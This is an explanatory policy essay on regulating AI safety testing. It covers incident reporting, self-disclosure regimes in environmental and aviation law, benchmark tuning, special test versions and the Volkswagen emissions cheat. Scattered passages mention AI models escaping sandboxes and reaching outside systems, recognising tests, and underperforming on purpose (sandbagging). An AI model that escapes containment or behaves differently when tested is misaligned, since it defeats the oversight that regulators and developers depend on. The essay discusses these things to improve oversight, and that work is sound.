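American authorities are interested in the same internal records. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny. A legal non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. California followed with its own lawsuit in November. Virkkunen has said several US states are investigating.

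The EU needs evidence about risk assessment, while the computer crime suit concerns unauthorised access to someone else's systems. A sentence that an engineer wrote to help colleagues, such as "we should have cut off the internet connection", could be quoted in both cases. American plaintiffs can also generally obtain a company's internal records during a lawsuit, so protection under EU law alone wouldn't reassure the company's lawyers.

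### Why a company might test less

Penalties can discourage testing, as an invented example shows. A new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, which a thorough test would find. If the company tests and finds the flaw, there is a 30% chance that the regulator later sees the records and fines the company €15 million for letting the flaw arise. If the company doesn't test, there is a 10% chance that an existing flaw causes a public incident, which leads to the same fine.

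The expected fine is €0.9 million with the test (0.2 × 0.3 × 15) and €0.3 million without it (0.2 × 0.1 × 15), so a company that pays for the test also triples its expected fine. The regulator could remove the difference by cutting the fine to €5 million for flaws that a company finds and fixes, or by getting better at catching companies that don't test, raising the chance from 10% to 30%. A public incident also drives away customers and leads to lawsuits, so companies have a reason to test whatever the fines are.

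The AI Act already reduces this problem, because most of its duties on advanced models concern process. A company that looks for a flaw, finds it and fixes it has done what Article 55 asks, and its log is its best defence. Skipping the test would itself be a breach. The log can be used against the company when it shows that nobody acted on a warning. A company can avoid that risk by responding to every warning or by preventing people from recording them.

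There is evidence of the second response in cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often took charge after a breach to keep the findings confidential in later lawsuits, and sometimes told investigators not to write a report, which left the company's security staff with less to learn from. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but it may also happen at AI companies, which hire from the same pool of lawyers and investigators.

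### What happened when regulators protected self-reporting

Environmental regulators have faced this problem for decades. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it promptly (within 21 days since 2000) and correct it. The company still pays back whatever it saved by breaking the law. Companies don't qualify if they are repeat offenders or if the violation caused serious harm. Many states have gone further, with laws that keep audit reports secret or grant immunity.

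In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel used data on facilities that used the EPA policy to study what predicted disclosure. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed. Both levers in the invented example therefore seem to work. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the same researchers found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But companies chose whether to disclose, so better-run ones may have been more likely to come forward and might have improved anyway.

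Other results are less encouraging. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found itself, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, often a matter of paperwork. Evans, Liu and Stafford's *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (2011) found that, at Michigan factories, audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous-waste rules.

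Aviation protects individuals more than companies. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. It removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish pilots, and many of them didn't trust the FAA with the reports.

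In 2001, Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network. The law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so immunity can't explain the whole increase. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer, although it's hard to fix problems that nobody reports.

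### When protection shelters wrongdoing

The main argument against protection is that a company can use it to avoid punishment for a violation it should have stopped. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme generally spared airlines a fine if they had already stopped the violation, and Southwest said it had. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General told Congress in 2008 that the airline had then operated more than 1,400 further flights with the aircraft, and that an FAA supervisor had let it do so. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million only after its own inspectors had raised the alarm, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

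The programme's rules were reasonable, but nobody checked whether the airline had met them. The AI Office would face the same risk with far fewer inspectors than the FAA. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties on AI providers already rely on the companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

The EPA's policy also excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. That makes sense for factories, since companies shouldn't get reduced penalties for doing compulsory checks. If the EU copied this exclusion, its policy would cover little of what matters in AI, because Article 55 already requires providers of the most advanced models to run adversarial tests.

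Aviation's distinction between near misses and accidents would fit better. Suppose a model gets out of its sandbox during a test, but the company's monitoring stops it before it reaches anyone else's computers. Nobody outside has been hurt, and other developers and the AI Office would benefit from knowing how it happened. The EU could promise not to base a fine on a prompt and accurate report of such an event if the company fixes the cause and hasn't had the same failure before. The Commission could still use evidence it obtained independently, so a company couldn't protect its logs by attaching them to a report. A separate body that can't issue fines, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, could receive the reports and pass on the lessons with names removed.

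This rule wouldn't have helped OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, because their models reached other organisations' systems. It might have led to more reports of earlier escapes that stayed within company networks, if there were any.

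## When the tested system differs from the one in use

Test logs and safety reports are useful only if they describe the system that people actually use. A company can run an honest test on a large sample and still get a result about something else. This happens for three main reasons:

- The developer tunes the system to a test it knows, so the system does well on that test and worse on similar tasks.
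- The developer submits a special version for testing and releases a different one.
- The system behaves differently when someone is testing it.

Neither a guard band nor a larger sample helps, because both deal only with random error.

### Tuning to a known test

The EU tested cars on the same fixed laboratory driving cycle from 1990 until 2017. Some manufacturers exploited leeway in its rules, for example on tyre pressure and whether the alternator was running. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars fell from 170 to 118 grams per km in official tests between 2001 and 2016. Estimated emissions on the road fell only from 182 to 165. The gap grew from 12 grams to 47 while the test stayed the same, so manufacturers were probably getting better at the test faster than they were making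 their cars cleaner.

AI developers can tune a model to a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine the ranking. Users write the questions, which should make tuning difficult, but *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of the site, found that 7.3% of a sample of questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The researchers also trained a model on varying amounts of data from the site. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of test questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

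LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model to grade the answers. The experiment therefore can't show how far a model would climb the real ranking, but it's still good evidence that training on a test's own material can raise the score without making the model much better at anything else.

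### Submitting a special version

The same researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Providers could see each version's score and choose which to publish, and one of Meta's models then appeared in second place. Some of the researchers had submitted models for Cohere, a competitor, but LMArena didn't dispute the figure of 27.

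Choosing the best score inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Suppose a provider submits 27 copies of one model and each score has a typical error of 10 points. On average, the best of the 27 scores will be about 20 points above the model's true level. Researchers tested this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them.

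LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise, but a provider that can pick its best score benefits from noise. LMArena also rejected the researchers' estimate that private testing could add about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappeared as new votes came in. The 11-point figure is plausible if the typical error is about 5 points. LMArena said any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for.

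The argument about new votes works for a leaderboard, which collects votes continuously. A compliance test usually happens once, so a lucky score would stay in the regulator's file. This is another reason to make providers report every attempt.

Meta's entry also differed from the model it released, a problem that more votes couldn't fix. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that the listed model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly released version to the site. The word "Experimental" was a hint, but few readers of the ranking would have understood from it that they couldn't download the second-placed model.

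The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Even if each score was accurate, no customer could get all of them from one model.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. From September 2025, LMArena marked scores based on votes cast before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also covers models that appear on the site shortly before their general release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

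Providers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them. The researchers had wanted Arena to publish every score and limit private versions, for example to three at a time, but the policy does neither.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently under test because the company had programmed them to. The first clear evidence came from a small study by engineers at West Virginia University, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). They fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment, drove them on five routes in California, and also tested two of them in the state regulator's laboratory. The report didn't name the makes, but the cars it called A and B were Volkswagens.

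| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the legal limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than 40% of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The engineers started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less, so a cold engine couldn't explain the difference. Car B averaged six times the limit on a journey of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. A short test on a flat motorway might therefore have found nothing wrong.

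The engineers warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions, and they measured the gap but did not establish its cause. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, with emissions of up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen admitted fitting such software to 11 million vehicles worldwide.

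The state laboratory was independent and had physical access to the cars, but its results were still misleading. Independence and access don't prevent this if the product can detect that it's in a laboratory.

AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, can underperform on purpose. A model could pick up this behaviour in training without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, which engineers had to write. A regulator might then find that a model behaves differently in testing and in use, without finding anyone who had cheated.

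### How European car testing changed

The European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that cars emitted far more on the road than in laboratories. After the Volkswagen scandal, several governments retested diesel cars from many manufacturers and found that almost all the recent models exceeded the limit on the road, sometimes more than tenfold. Some of the excess came from illegal software, and some from designs that limited emissions under the test's conditions but did little to limit them otherwise.

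Since September 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass a road test as well as an improved laboratory test. A driver takes the car through urban, rural and motorway traffic with portable measuring equipment on board. Average emissions must be within the limit for both the whole trip and the urban part. Because this equipment is less precise than a laboratory's, the EU at first allowed diesel cars 168 mg of nitrogen oxides per km, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. It cut the multiple to 1.43 and then, in September 2023, to 1.1.

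The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) describes road tests of 117 cars. Roughly 90 had needed to pass the road test for approval, and all of them met its limits, while most of the older diesels emitted up to several grams per km. Manufacturers had tuned their cars to the new test, but it was close enough to ordinary driving that they had to fit better pollution controls and keep them on.

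The road test also has published limits. It doesn't cover temperatures below −7°C or aggressive driving, so manufacturers could still design cars that are clean only under the test's conditions. The research centre's good results don't rule this out, because they all come from within those conditions. The European Court of Auditors suggested testing cars in use outside those conditions.

Other changes deal with this more directly:

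- Manufacturers must declare how their emission controls behave in different conditions. If inspectors later find an undeclared strategy, that is a breach in itself.
- Authorities must test cars already on the road. They have to check one for every 40,000 newly registered, with a minimum of five, and at least 20% of the checks must cover exhaust emissions. For the Netherlands, this came to about three cars a year.
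- The Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*.
- Recognised outside groups can run tests that count towards enforcement, although portable equipment costs around €80,000.

The newest standard, Euro 7, adds rules on monitoring systems built into the car, according to EU Monitor. Libnanews' *Euro 7* reports that the standard has applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later.

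### Remedies for each purpose

| Remedy | Works best against | In enforcement | In risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Special versions and different behaviour under test | Inspectors use the service as ordinary customers | Safety staff test the live product without telling the team that built it |
| Undisclosed questions | Tuning | The regulator keeps a secret bank and renews it | One team writes the questions and the developers don't see them |
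| Version checks | Special versions | The provider certifies which version it tested, and the regulator can check | Staff record which version each result describes |
| Monitoring in use | All three | The regulator compares incident reports with the provider's test results | The company compares failures in use with the rate its tests predicted |

An inspector who signs up as an ordinary customer sees what the public sees, and the provider has no reason to treat that account differently. When the AI Office tests a model openly, the provider knows about the testing, but the Commission can have logging switched off, which makes it harder for the provider to see what the testers are doing. Anonymous tests can only start once the model is on sale, so a safety team can't rely on them to find dangers before release.

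Secret questions are good at exposing a system that has been tuned to published ones. Suppose a chatbot gives safe answers to 95% of 1,000 published questions but only 88% of 500 secret ones of the same kind and difficulty. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large in samples of this size. A regulator could disregard the higher score, and a safety team would know that its own test was no longer informative. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally difficult, which someone other than the developer should check.

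A tester can compare versions of a model using a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file containing the model's weights. A matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the same. The provider could still have changed the filters, the tools or the model's standing instructions, any of which can change its answers. AI companies also update their products often, so a regulator needs a dated record of the whole system that the provider was running.

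Monitoring can reveal problems that no test was designed to find. Suppose a company's tests predict one harmful answer in 1,000 conversations, but a random sample of 10,000 real conversations contains 60 harmful answers instead of about 10. The model may behave differently in use, or real users may ask harder questions than the testers did. The safety team can add safeguards before it knows the cause, but a regulator needs to know the cause before acting.

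### Misleading yourself and misleading a regulator

A company that tests a model only for its own information gains nothing from a misleadingly good result. If its developers train the model on the safety team's questions, the model can then pass the test without becoming safer, and the managers who approve the release will wrongly believe the danger is gone. The company mainly deceives itself, though its users may be harmed. Individual staff may still benefit from such a result, for example if their bonus depends on the launch date, so the people who write the tests shouldn't report to the people who build the model.

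If the company gives the result to somebody else, it may be deceiving them too. Publishing a special version's score as the product's could breach the kind of duty to be truthful that the FTC enforced against Workado.

In enforcement, the deception can be a second offence. Volkswagen broke US law by selling cars that polluted too much, and then faced criminal charges for hiding it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions* (2017) lists three felonies: conspiring to defraud the United States and the company's customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing the cars with false statements about their compliance.

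Volkswagen's criminal penalty was $2.8 billion, and it agreed to pay another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims by the EPA and the customs service. Together these come to about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States, not counting the cost of buying back or repairing the cars. By contrast, the European Court of Auditors found in 2019 that no EU member state had fined a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules, although some had used consumer law.

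The AI Act treats supplying misleading information as a separate offence from breaching its other duties, so a provider that answered a formal request with results from a special version of its model would risk a fine even if the model on sale met every other duty. An honest mistake about versions might lead to the same request and correction, but it should count for less when the regulator sets the fine. Dated version records would make it much easier for a provider to show that it had made a mistake.

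### Can a regulator keep its test secret?

Fair notice is one reason for fixed tests, but it covers only the requirement and how inspectors will judge it, not the date of the inspection or the exact questions. Car manufacturers, for example, know the emission limit and the range of conditions in the EU's road test, but not which of their cars an authority will pick or which roads the driver will take.

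A secret question bank would give AI providers similar notice if its categories and scoring guide were published. If inspectors tested outside those categories and found something alarming, they could demand an explanation or investigate a systemic risk, but they shouldn't treat the result as a failed test.

Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a provider to defend itself, because questions can be ambiguous, graders can be wrong, and nobody outside the regulator can spot the errors. A provider facing a fine should therefore see every question it failed, with its answers and the grader's reasons. If a chatbot failed 130 of 1,000 questions, the regulator would then have to replace those 130. An independent expert could confidentially check whether the other 870 were a fair sample.

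The European rule on declared emission strategies suggests a way to avoid part of the conflict. A law could forbid providers to make a system behave differently because it is being tested, and require them to declare any difference between the version they submit and the version they sell. Providers could comply with both rules without seeing any of the test questions. Inspectors could enforce the rules by comparing the results of announced and unannounced tests. Because a model could pick up such behaviour in training, they would need evidence of what the provider knew before treating it as deliberate cheating.
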